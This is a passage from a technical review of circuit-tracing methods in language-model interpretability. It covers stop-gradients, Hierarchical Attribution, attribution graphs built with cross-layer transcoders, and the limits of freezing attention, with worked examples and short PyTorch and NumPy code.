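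The formula is still correct for the Pythia models that Marks and colleagues describe. These models run attention and the MLP in parallel. Both read the stream as it was before the layer, so attention can't affect the MLP in the same layer. If C reads a instead of a + B, its slope with respect to a is 0.5 and the total slope from a to y is 0.7. Subtracting −0.8 for B and 0.5 for C leaves 1, the correct direct slope.

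Many other transformers, including GPT-2, run attention first and feed the result to the MLP. Applying the method to them requires another edge, from attention to the MLP of the same layer, and more care with the derivatives. Even the simple edges get the wrong scores if every node in between recomputes. For example, the slope from a to C comes out as 0.1 instead of 0.5. Cutting the gradients at the intermediate nodes fixes this and gives the direct slopes without subtraction. Another fix is to keep the subtraction but use the direct slope from each intermediate node to d. B then contributes −0.8 × 1 and C contributes 0.1 × 1, for a total of −0.7. Subtracting this from the full slope of 0.3 gives a direct slope of 1. Each route is subtracted once, at the last intermediate node it passes through.

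The formula's notation doesn't distinguish total from direct derivatives, though this doesn't matter for Pythia. Before using an implementation on a sequential model, the analyst should check in the code which derivatives it computes. An easy test is to run it on a network like this one, where the answer should be 1, not 1.4.

### Stop-gradients for bookkeeping

Marks and colleagues do use a stop-gradient, but for another purpose. To make features part of the computation graph, they rewrite each activation x during the forward pass as its reconstruction x̂ plus the error ε. The natural way to compute the error is x − x̂, so the rewritten activation is

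x_new = x̂ + (x − x̂)

Each feature now occurs twice with opposite signs, once in x̂ and once in −x̂. Its gradient is therefore zero, however much it matters to the model. A stop-gradient on the error solves this:

x_new = x̂ + sg(x − x̂)

The forward value is still exactly x, but a feature now gets the correct gradient, which is the gradient at x_new times the feature's direction.

However, this fix breaks the gradients of earlier nodes. Because x_new always equals x, the gradient should pass from one to the other unchanged. With the error detached, the gradient reaches x only through the autoencoder and loses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues therefore add a pass-through gradient, which overwrites the gradient at x with the gradient at x_new during the backward pass.

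Suppose x is a single number, 2, and the autoencoder has one feature, f = 0.9x, which it decodes as x̂ = f. The reconstruction is 1.8 and the error is 0.2. If the metric is 3x_new, both gradients should be 3.

| Backward pass | Gradient at f | Gradient at x |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0 | 3 |
| stop-gradient on the error | 3 | 2.7 |
| stop-gradient and pass-through | 3 | 3 |

If each autoencoder loses 10% of the gradient, a route through six of them would keep only 53%. If the ReLU in an autoencoder has switched off every feature, no gradient gets through.

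This stop-gradient is meant to give the correct gradient for each feature, with nothing held fixed. Marks and colleagues point out that the same feature gradients can be computed without it, by running the unmodified model, taking the gradient at x, and multiplying it by each feature's direction. The cuts in the previous section, by contrast, changed what the gradient measured. Without the pass-through gradient, the same stop-gradient on the error would also make a real cut, and the gradients at earlier nodes would measure only the influence that travels through features while the errors stay at their clean values. An analyst might want to measure this, but it isn't the total effect.

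Another detach in the same method saves compute. An error term d is a vector with as many entries as the residual stream, so finding its derivative with respect to an earlier node normally takes one backward pass per entry. The edge score needs only the product of that derivative with g = ∇_d m, the gradient of the metric m with respect to d. Marks and colleagues therefore compute g in one backward pass, detach it, and run a second backward pass from the single number g · d. Because g is detached, the second pass differentiates only d, and the result is the same as if they had computed the full matrix of derivatives.

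Some current work avoids error terms by going back to neurons as the nodes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and build a gradient-based method for tracing circuits of neurons. A neuron's activation is already part of the model's computation, so using it requires no reconstruction or pass-through gradient.

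## Can non-candidates be cut while the gradient is still being computed?

So far the analyst has chosen the candidate set before taking any gradient. This is hard with learned features, because one prompt activates thousands of them and nobody knows beforehand which ones matter. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Hierarchical Attribution, which chooses the candidates during the backward pass instead. It scores each node when the gradient reaches it and cuts it immediately if the score is too low.

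They applied it to GPT-2 small, with transcoders in place of the MLPs and sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs. Each has 24,576 features. Going by the averages they report, about 1,855 of these features are active per token, or roughly 26,000 on a 14-token prompt. They hold the attention patterns at their clean values, so the activation of each active feature is a weighted sum of the activations before it:

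a_u = Σᵥ kᵥᵤ aᵥ

Here kᵥᵤ is the weight of the edge from v to u. The leaves, which are the nodes without inputs, are the features of the token embeddings, the position embeddings, and the error terms of the autoencoders and transcoders. The root is the output under study, such as the logit of one token. Ge and colleagues remove all the error terms at the start, because no one can interpret them.

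### The algorithm

The algorithm starts at the root and works backwards, reaching a node only after it has dealt with every later node that reads it. At each node it does three things:

1. It adds up the gradients of the later nodes, each multiplied by the weight of the connecting edge.
2. It multiplies the sum by the node's activation to get the node's score.
3. If the score is below a threshold τ, it sets the node's gradient to zero. Otherwise it keeps the node and passes the gradient on.

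A zero gradient in the third step is a cut, so earlier nodes get no credit for influence that passes through the excluded node. The whole procedure takes one backward pass. PyTorch lets the programmer attach a function, called a hook, that modifies a tensor's gradient on its way back, and this is enough to run the algorithm on the example network:

```python
import torch

def prune(node, tau=0.05):
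    value = node.detach()
    def hook(grad):
        keep = grad * value >= tau
        return grad * keep
    node.register_hook(hook)

a = torch.tensor(1.0, requires_grad=True)
B = -0.8 * a
prune(B)
C = 0.5 * (a + B)
prune(C)
y = a + B + C
y.backward()
print((a.grad * a).item())
```

C comes first, and its ordinary score of 0.1 is above 0.05, so it stays. Because C is still connected, B also has its ordinary score, −1.2, which is below 0.05, so the hook cuts B. The code then prints a gradient of 1.5 for node a instead of 0.3. The hook compares scores entry by entry, so it can also prune a whole vector of feature activations.

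### Why not prune afterwards?

The usual approach is to score every node with one ordinary backward pass and then discard the low-scoring ones. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes Marks and colleagues' selection step as keeping the features whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. Ge and colleagues object that such a score may include influence through nodes that the analyst then leaves out of the circuit.

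For example, suppose a feature p affects the output only through ten later features, each of which contributes 0.04, and the threshold is 0.05. An ordinary backward pass gives p a score of 0.4, so p stays in the circuit even though all ten features that connect it to the output are cut. Hierarchical Attribution cuts the ten features first, so no gradient reaches p and it is cut too. In general, every node the algorithm keeps has a route to the output through other nodes it kept.

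But p contributed 0.4 to the output, and neither circuit contains that influence. A threshold on single nodes misses any effect spread across many weak nodes, and cutting those nodes during the backward pass also misses everything that acts only through them. The algorithm never returns to a node it has cut, so a decision near the output affects the scores of all nodes earlier in the network.

### What the leaf scores add up to

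Ge and colleagues prove that the scores of the leaves add up to the activation of the root, both in the full graph and after they delete nodes:

a_root = Σ (scores of the leaves)

The root's activation is a weighted sum of the activations before it. We can replace each of those with its own weighted sum until only leaves remain. Each leaf's coefficient is then a sum over its paths to the root, which is its gradient, so each term is a leaf's activation times its gradient. The analyst can therefore calculate how much of the output a circuit accounts for without running the model again.

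In the example network, a is the only leaf, and its uncut score of 0.3 equals the output. Cutting B raises the score to 1.5, which is the output of a network without B (a + 0.5a). Holding B at its clean value gives the same gradient but leaves the output at 0.3. The leaf sum is then 1.2 higher than the output because it leaves out the constant −1.2 that B contributes, directly and through C.

The theorem requires the attention patterns and layer normalization scales to stay fixed, since otherwise the edge weights would change with the activations. It also requires active features to stay active. Suppose a feature receives 1 from one node and −0.6 from another, so its activation is 0.4. If we delete the first node, the linear graph gives the feature a value of −0.6, but a real ReLU would output 0. The leaf sum is therefore the output of a linear graph that keeps the clean run's on/off pattern,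 and it may differ from what the model would compute with the same nodes removed.

Biases need separate treatment. Ge and colleagues trained their dictionaries without a decoder bias to simplify circuit analysis, but their encoders do have a bias, which the proof leaves out. Without it, the scores can fail to sum to the output. With the nonlinear version of B from the second section, −0.8 · max(0, a − 0.5), the output at a = 1 is 0.9, but a's score is only 0.3. The missing 0.6 is the bias inside B, −0.5, multiplied by its gradient, −1.2. Counting each active feature's bias as another leaf makes the sum correct again. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image-generating diffusion models, instead collects the biases in a single term and leaves it out of the decomposition.

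The error terms are also leaves, so without them the leaf sum no longer equals the model's logit, even before any pruning. The error terms aren't small, because the transcoders explained 73% to 94% of the variance in the MLP outputs, depending on the layer, and the autoencoders explained 69% to 92% for attention.

### The test on GPT-2 small

Ge and colleagues compared pruning by Hierarchical Attribution with pruning by standard attribution on indirect object identification, a common test task in circuit research. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the name "Mary". They used 20 prompts and 30 thresholds, and measured how much of the logit each circuit recovered relative to the number of nodes it had left. They report that Hierarchical Attribution consistently did better, and show this in a plot without stating the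 size of the advantage in the text.

The result makes sense given the example with p, because standard attribution can include features that no longer connect to anything but still count toward the circuit's node total. But 20 prompts from one task on one small model are limited evidence. The measure of success is also calculated from the same linear graph that the method prunes, so the test can't show whether the circuit would predict the effect of an intervention on the real model.

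They also used the method to compare the sentence above with a version that starts "When John and Mary". The circuits involved the same attention heads that earlier work had found for this task, and head-level analysis had treated the two prompts as the same case. But the circuits used different features in those heads. The model relied on a feature for a name that follows "and" when Mary came second, and on a feature for the likely main topic of the text when she came first.

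### Negative scores

The rule that Ge and colleagues print compares the score itself with a positive threshold, not its absolute value. It therefore drops every node with a negative score, however large. Feature activations are never negative in their graph, so a negative score means that the feature lowers the output. (B has a negative activation in the example network, but we could equally treat it as a feature with activation 0.8 that writes in the negative direction, and its score would be the same.)

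In the example, the rule cuts B, the node with the largest effect after the output itself, and keeps C, whose score is only 0.1. In the resulting circuit, a gets 1.5, but the output is 0.3. If we compare absolute values instead, B stays, a gets 0.3, and the leaf sum is correct.

This also makes the test harder to interpret. If logit recovery is the leaf sum as a share of the logit, a circuit could score well because it leaves out nodes that suppress the logit. The circuit of a and C, for example, recovers 500% of the output, which would count against it only if the measure penalized values above 100%.

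In one of the paper's case studies, Ge and colleagues examined a feature that is active inside square brackets. They found that opening brackets activate it and closing brackets suppress it, largely through the same attention head. After an inner pair of brackets had closed, the main positive contribution was 314% of the feature's actual activation, so negative contributions must have cancelled most of it. They found this suppression by inspecting direct contributions by hand. If they had run the printed algorithm with this feature as the root, it would have discarded the closing-bracket features and left a circuit that can't explain why the activation falls when a bracket closes.

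A signed threshold is reasonable for finding which features promote an output, but not for explaining how large the output is. Neither the text nor the pseudocode includes an absolute value, though the experiments may have used different code. The October 2025 file listing for the same group's public library, *Language Model SAEs*, has no module named after the method, so it doesn't show whether they did.

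Even with absolute values, cutting during the backward pass can give a worse circuit than pruning afterwards. Suppose we raise the threshold to 0.25 in the example network. The algorithm cuts C and keeps B, which has a score of −0.8. Node a now has a gradient of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm cuts it too. The circuit then contains B but not the only node that B reads. Standard attribution with absolute values would have kept both a and B, because a's score without any cuts is 0.3.

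No threshold can recover a feature that other features have suppressed completely, because its activation is zero and it isn't in the graph. *DifFRACT* avoids this problem for the feature it explains by decomposing the input to that feature's ReLU instead of the output. The input can be negative, and its decomposition shows what is suppressing the feature.

### Does this avoid backup behaviour?

Researchers often evaluate a circuit by replacing all activations outside it with zeros or averages (ablation). Later components may then compensate for the damage (self-repair), making the circuit look more complete than it is. Ge and colleagues say their evaluation avoids this problem because it computes a circuit's contribution without changing the forward pass.

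Nothing compensates if nothing has changed, so the method neither triggers backup behaviour nor measures it. A backup feature that is inactive on the clean run has no node in the graph, and a backup head keeps its clean attention pattern. The leaf sum describes only how the output came about on this run. Someone who plans to remove a component to change the model's behaviour needs to know what the model would do without it, and predicting that requires a real intervention, with the compensation included.

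### Later methods

Dunefsky and colleagues' 2024 transcoder paper also prunes while tracing. Its search starts at the output feature and extends paths backwards one step at a time, keeping only the N paths with the highest attributions at each step. It then merges the surviving paths into a graph. Hierarchical Attribution adds up all the surviving paths from a node before deciding whether to keep it, while this search ranks each path separately. Large positive and negative paths therefore can't cancel before the selection, but the search can still drop a node whose influence is spread over many weak paths.

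*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses this path search to build a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, working backwards from the logits. *DifFRACT* also alternates between expanding a graph and pruning it. These methods closely resemble Hierarchical Attribution, but they don't apply its rule.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which developed the method, has since moved towards a different kind of graph. The current version of its software library, *Llamascopium*, lists the 2024 work as "hierarchical tracing" and includes a newer approach from February 2026, Complete Replacement Models, which use sparse substitutes for the attention layers as well as the MLPs. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* (2026), these models extend Anthropic's circuit-tracing work, and Neuronpedia users can generate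 graphs with them for the model Qwen3-1.7B.

Other recent work computes the whole graph before pruning it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds a full graph for each prompt to Gemma-3-4b-it, then removes the edges whose absolute attribution is close to zero, so it keeps strong negative edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) runs one backward pass per target node to obtain all the edges into it, then computes the total influence of every node and edge. This takes far more backward passes than Hierarchical Attribution, but the analyst can later change the pruning threshold without recomputing gradients.

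## How do attribution graphs make direct effects exact?

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses an algorithm that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. The algorithm cuts the gradient at every nonlinear part of the model. The computation that remains between any two nodes is linear, so the gradient gives direct effects exactly. A separate calculation then adds the indirect effects back.

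Ameisen and colleagues call the result an attribution graph. It describes one prompt, and its nodes are token embeddings, active features, reconstruction errors and output logits. Ge and colleagues had already built linear graphs from transcoder features, but they removed the errors and pruned during the backward pass. Ameisen and colleagues keep the errors and prune only after computing the edges.

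### Cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary transcoder feature writes only to the output of the MLP it imitates. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the features of all layers up to ℓ:

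ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

Here a_k holds the feature activations at layer k, and D_{k→ℓ} holds the decoder vectors that write from layer k to layer ℓ. Training works much as it does for an ordinary transcoder, but sums the reconstruction error over all layers.

Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7%.

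Cross-layer features shorten the paths in the graphs. Models often amplify the same information over several layers, and per-layer transcoders represent each step with another feature. On an analogy prompt that ends with "Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph reduced these to features in the first layer. The average path from the embeddings to the logits was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer features and 3.7 with per-layer features.

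The shorter cross-layer graph can also hide part of the mechanism. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. If the original model also works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

### The local replacement model

If we simply swap the transcoders in for the MLPs, the model's output changes, because the transcoders are imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, the local replacement model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes the steps:

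1. Run the original model on the prompt and replace each MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction plus an error vector, which is whatever the reconstruction missed.
2. Detach the attention patterns, so that every head becomes a fixed linear map.
3. Detach the denominators in layer normalization, which are the numbers that it divides the residual stream by.
4. Detach the feature activations, so that no gradient passes through an MLP.

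The error vectors make every activation and logit match its original value on this prompt. They would be wrong on another prompt, so the analyst has to recompute them for each one.

Step 4 turns every MLP's bracket into I in the product from the second section. Each attention layer's bracket keeps both terms, but the layer's Jacobian is now constant. A "direct" edge can therefore pass through any number of attention heads, as long as it does not pass through any other feature.

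### The weight of an edge

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s → t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

- a_s is the activation of the source.
- d_{s,ℓ} is the decoder vector with which the source writes to layer ℓ. The sum runs over all the layers it writes to before the target reads the stream.
- J_ℓ is the frozen Jacobian, which describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention heads carry a vector from layer ℓ to the target's input.
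- e_t is the target's encoder vector.

In a simple example, the residual stream has two numbers per token. A source feature at the first token has an activation of 2 and a single decoder vector, (1, 0.5), so it writes (2, 1). A head at the second token reads the stream without normalization. It gives the first token an attention weight of 0.5, and its linear map swaps the two numbers, so it adds 0.5 · (1, 2) = (0.5, 1) at the second token. The normalization before the target has a denominator of 2, which gives (0.25, 0.5). If the target's encoder vector is (2, 1), the edge weight is 2 · 0.25 + 1 · 0.5 = 1.

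If both features were at the same token, the source's vector would also reach the target through the residual stream, so the Jacobian would include the identity as well as the head's term.

In practice, the software sets the gradient at the target's input to the target's encoder vector and makes one backward pass. In the example, the gradient (2, 1) becomes (1, 0.5) after the normalization and (0.25, 0.5) after the head. Its dot product with the decoder vector is 0.5, and multiplying by the activation of 2 gives 1 again. The same pass computes the gradient at every earlier layer and token, so it scores all the edges into this target.

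For a logit, the software starts from the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector, which removes a part that the softmax ignores.

A feature's preactivation, its value before the activation function, is the sum of the weights of all the edges into it, plus any biases. If a source feature adds 0.5 to a target's preactivation per unit of activation, then raising the source's activation from 2 to 3 while the other features keep their values raises the target's preactivation by exactly 0.5. This proportionality holds for a change of any size because every step between the two features is now linear. Attribution patching instead extrapolates from a local slope.

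### What "exact" leaves out

The weights are exact for the local replacement model, but the original model can respond differently. Suppose the transcoder for B in the example network computes −0.7a instead of −0.8a. At a = 1, an error term of −0.1 makes up the difference, and the output is still 0.3. If we set a to 0 and let everything recompute, B would be 0 in the original network, but the replacement model keeps the error at −0.1, so B becomes −0.1, C becomes −0.05 and the output becomes −0.15. The total effect of setting a to 0 is therefore −0.45 in the replacement model and −0.3 in the original network, although the direct edge from a to the output has a weight of 1 in both.

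In a real model, the errors also depend on the input, but error nodes have no incoming edges, so when one strongly influences the output, the graph can't show where that influence came from. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model refusing a scrambled request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the features behind the refusal back to the prompt.

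A transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might still compute its outputs differently from the original model, and would then respond differently to unusual inputs or interventions. Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness as how closely the replacement model's responses to changes match the original's.

Because attention is frozen, the edges show what a head copied but not why it attended to that position. An effect is "direct" only in the sense that no other node of this graph lies between the two nodes it connects, so another choice of nodes would give different direct effects.

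Attribution graphs also omit features that are inactive on the prompt, as do the graphs of Ge and colleagues. In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that the model suppresses when it recognizes a name. They compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin and looked at the features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

### Recovering indirect influence

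Direct edges are enough to reconstruct the total effects within the replacement model. Treat B, as in the previous section, as a feature with activation 0.8 that writes in the negative direction. The slopes are then 0.8 from a to B, 0.5 from a to C, −0.5 from B to C, and 1, −1 and 1 from a, B and C to the output. Put these into a matrix W. The entries of W² cover the routes with one node in between, and those of W³ cover the routes with two. The graph has no cycles, so the higher powers are zero. Adding up the entries from a to the output gives

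1 + (−0.8 + 0.5) + (−0.4) = 0.3

which is the uncut gradient.

Ameisen and colleagues use the same sum to rank nodes, but they change the matrix first. They start from the edge weights, take absolute values, and divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they add up to 1. With N for the resulting matrix,

influence = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

For the example network, the calculation takes a few lines:

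```python
import numpy as np

# rows are targets and columns are sources: a, B, C, output
A = np.array([[0.0,  0.0, 0.0, 0.0],
              [0.8,  0.0, 0.0, 0.0],
              [0.5, -0.4, 0.0, 0.0],
              [1.0, -0.8, 0.1, 0.0]])
N = np.abs(A)
N = N / np.maximum(N.sum(axis=1, keepdims=True), 1e-8)
I = np.eye(4)
print((np.linalg.inv(I - N) - I)[3])
```

The influence on the output is 1 for a, 0.44 for B and 0.05 for C. Node a gets 1 because every route back from the output ends there. These scores no longer show the actual total effect of 0.3 or that B lowers the output.

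Taking absolute values has the advantage that pruning keeps B, which has a large effect, whereas the signed threshold of Ge and colleagues removed it. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but that would give B an influence of zero. Analysts still see the edges' signs. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

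Normalization makes a node whose inputs nearly cancel look the same as one whose inputs agree. Suppose C receives 0.5 from a and −0.4 from B, for a total of 0.1. After normalization the shares are 0.56 and 0.44, the same as if B had contributed +0.4 and the total were 0.9. An influence score is therefore a share of the weight flowing through the graph and can't be converted into a change in the logit.

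To prune the graph, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps the smallest set of top-ranked nodes that together hold 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by its normalized weight times the influence of the node it enters, and keeps the top-scoring edges that account for 98% of the total score. In the example network, the 80% threshold keeps a and B and drops C. The two remaining nodes hold 96% of the influence, but their direct edges to the output add up to 0.2 instead of 0.3.

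With these thresholds, which they call arbitrary, Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The table below shows how different node thresholds changed the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from errors and pruned nodes.

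| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### How well do the graphs describe the original model?

The local replacement model always gives the original model's output, so a matching output doesn't show that the graph is right. A harder test is to run the transcoders without error corrections and with attention recomputed. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with the largest cross-layer transcoder for their 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's in about 50% of cases. They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so this figure doesn't describe ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

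The replacement score is the share of a graph's influence that begins in the token embeddings rather than in error nodes. In the example with the imperfect transcoder for B, 6% of the influence on the output begins in the error, so the score is 0.94. Ameisen and colleagues report that one example prompt had a replacement score of 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones. So even in the better graph, 39% of the influence was unexplained. The completeness scores were much closer, 0.80 and 0.78, because explained immediate inputs to a node count towards completeness even when the path further back leads to errors.

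Interventions test the graph's predictions more directly. Ameisen and colleagues use a procedure they call constrained patching. They change a feature's contribution to the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, hold those outputs at the modified values, and let the later layers recompute. Attention patterns stay frozen throughout. When they switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts this way, the graphs' influence scores and the measured effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72.

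That is fairly good agreement, but the test compares only the sizes of effects, because influence has no sign. Some of the agreement is also built in. Ameisen and colleagues point out that with frozen attention, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because the edge weight and the intervention use the same decoder vector, linear map and encoder vector. The experiment can only really test the next step, such as whether suppressing feature A lowers feature C after lowering feature B.

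In another test on the same number of prompts, indirect influence was the best of three predictors of how much the output distribution changes when a feature is switched off. The direct edge to the logit came second, and the feature's activation third. The multi-step paths therefore contain information about the original model that the direct edges lack.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studies how Qwen-3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". The attribution graphs contained features for the word the model was going to say after the article, such as "accountant". Switching these features off made the models worse at producing "an", and setting them to five times their usual activation improved performance on "an" examples that the models had got wrong. The paper then repeated both interventions while freezing all the other features,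 which leaves only the direct effect. Switching the features off now did less harm, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Much of their influence must therefore have passed through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an".

Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, again with attention frozen in both, and compared how the residual streams responded. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over the following layers. The sizes of the changes diverged more than their directions, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalization denominators are responsible.

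The case studies mostly matched the graphs' predictions, but they were coarser tests, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the layer range with the largest effect. On the prompt "36+59=", for instance, Haiku's graph showed separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which is consistent with the model keeping the tens digit and computing the last digit from 9+9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92 (from 6+6), but it gave 91.

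### Open implementations

Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led development of circuit-tracer, an open library that computes these graphs. It first supported per-layer transcoders for small Gemma and Llama models, and later added Qwen-3 models and cross-layer transcoders. To limit computation, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* ran backward passes for only the 7,500 most influential features and for enough logits to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. Computing a graph took seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

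In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. They report that the cross-layer transcoders achieved higher replacement scores, even with about the same number of parameters, but that the per-layer ones weren't dramatically worse. In many cases, there were still too many error nodes for the researchers to trace the important circuits.

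A more accurate replacement model doesn't always give a more complete graph. After extra training to match GPT-2's output probabilities, one set of transcoders had a KL divergence of 0.20 from the original model, down from 0.33, but its replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Training is the most compute-intensive part of using the cross-layer version, because every feature needs a decoder vector for each later layer. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released an open library that trains cross-layer transcoders and passes them to circuit-tracer. They trained one for a Llama model with one billion parameters in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. For this model and GPT-2, they report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.61 above, which comes from a single prompt and a different model.

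### Neurons, images and diffusion models

The same approach works with other nodes and other kinds of model. The table shows what each version holds constant.

| Work | Units for the MLPs | Held at clean values |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | cross-layer transcoder features plus errors | attention patterns, normalization denominators, MLP outputs |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | per-layer transcoder features plus errors | the same |
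| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | per-layer transcoder features plus errors | the same |
| *DifFRACT* | features of transcoders that also receive the denoising step, plus errors | the same, with attention shared between text and image |
| Arora and colleagues | the model's own neurons, without errors | attention patterns, normalization denominators, one factor of the activation function |

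Arora and colleagues avoid transcoders by making the MLP's own activation function linear. Llama models use SiLU, which multiplies x by a number σ(x) between 0 and 1. Holding σ(x) at its value from the clean run makes the function linear and keeps its output on that run correct. Like the replaced slope in the second section, this linear version is exact when x becomes 0 but not for other changes. For example, if x changes from 1 to 2, the linear version gives 1.46 and the real function gives 1.76.

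Llama's MLPs also multiply two computed numbers, and multiplying each factor by its ordinary gradient credits it with the entire product. If the factors are 2 and 3, this gives 6 twice, for a total of 12. Arora and colleagues halve the gradient at each product, which brings the total back to 6.

They tested the method on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, choosing neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluating them on 40 others. They replaced the activations of neurons outside the circuit with their averages in the original model. Keeping about 200 neurons was enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and replacing the activations of those neurons instead removed nearly all of that preference. This is strong evidence that the neurons matter for the task, but the experiment tests the choice of nodes, not the weights of the edges between them.

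*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extended circuit-tracer to Gemma-3-4B-it, which takes images as well as text. Its image tokens can attend to later image tokens, so edges in the attribution graph can run in both directions across the image. In one experiment, the paper gave the model a picture of Mars, suppressed the Mars features and activated Earth features, and the output changed to match. However, it judged the results by inspection and ran the interventions with the transcoders in place of the MLPs, so the experiments show that the features control the replacement model, which is weaker evidence about the original.

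*DifFRACT* traces features in FLUX.1, which generates an image from noise in several denoising steps. The model processes text and image tokens in separate streams that interact through attention, so the frozen attention produces edges from one stream to the other. Each graph explains one feature at one denoising step. An image has 1,024 token positions at the resolution used, and a typical graph for an image feature starts with about 10,000 nodes. *DifFRACT* merges the nodes for the same feature at different positions by adding their edges. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold, but a positive edge at one position can then cancel a negative edge at another.

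The interventions use a transcoder only in place of the MLP that contains the changed feature. The rest of the model runs normally, including later layers that the graphs don't cover. For ten of the experiments, annotators compared the images before and after without knowing which was which. With the same number of interventions, changing features chosen from the graph corrected a wrong default colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time as the target.

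## What is lost when attention patterns and normalization are held fixed?

The attribution graphs in the previous section have exact edges because they hold attention patterns and normalization denominators at their clean values. They therefore omit any influence that acts by changing a pattern or a denominator.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

As the third section described, a head's queries and keys control where it attends, and its values control what it copies. For a head at position q,

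output_q = Σₖ A_qk · W_OV x_k

Here x_k is the residual stream at position k and W_OV is the fixed map that turns it into the head's output. The attention weights A_qk come from a softmax over the scores

s_qk = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where W_QK combines the query and key matrices. By the product rule, a small change in the stream changes the output by

Σₖ A_qk · W_OV Δx_k + Σₖ ΔA_qk · W_OV x_k

Freezing the attention pattern removes the second sum. The residual stream at the query position, x_q, affects the head's output mostly through that sum, so its features get almost no credit for what the head moves to that position.

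Suppose a head at the last token can attend to two earlier tokens, with values 1 and 0. A feature f at the last token adds 2f to the first token's attention score, and the scores are otherwise zero. At f = 1 the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the head outputs 0.88. Removing the feature makes the weights equal and lowers the output by 0.38, to 0.5. But with a frozen pattern, the feature's attribution score is zero, and the whole 0.88 is attributed to the first token.

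In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had very little influence in their graph. They suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph misses because attention patterns are held fixed.

In other cases, the attribution graph omits the whole mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Small attention-only models do this with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features to the "Sally" output, but nothing in it explains why the model selected that token. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended traces the answer "B" back to the tokens of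 option B, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts on which this problem makes their graphs "essentially useless".

### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

The score s_qk, before the softmax, is linear in the stream at each of the two positions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this to explain it. They write both streams as sums of autoencoder features and multiply out:

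s_qk = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms with a bias or an error

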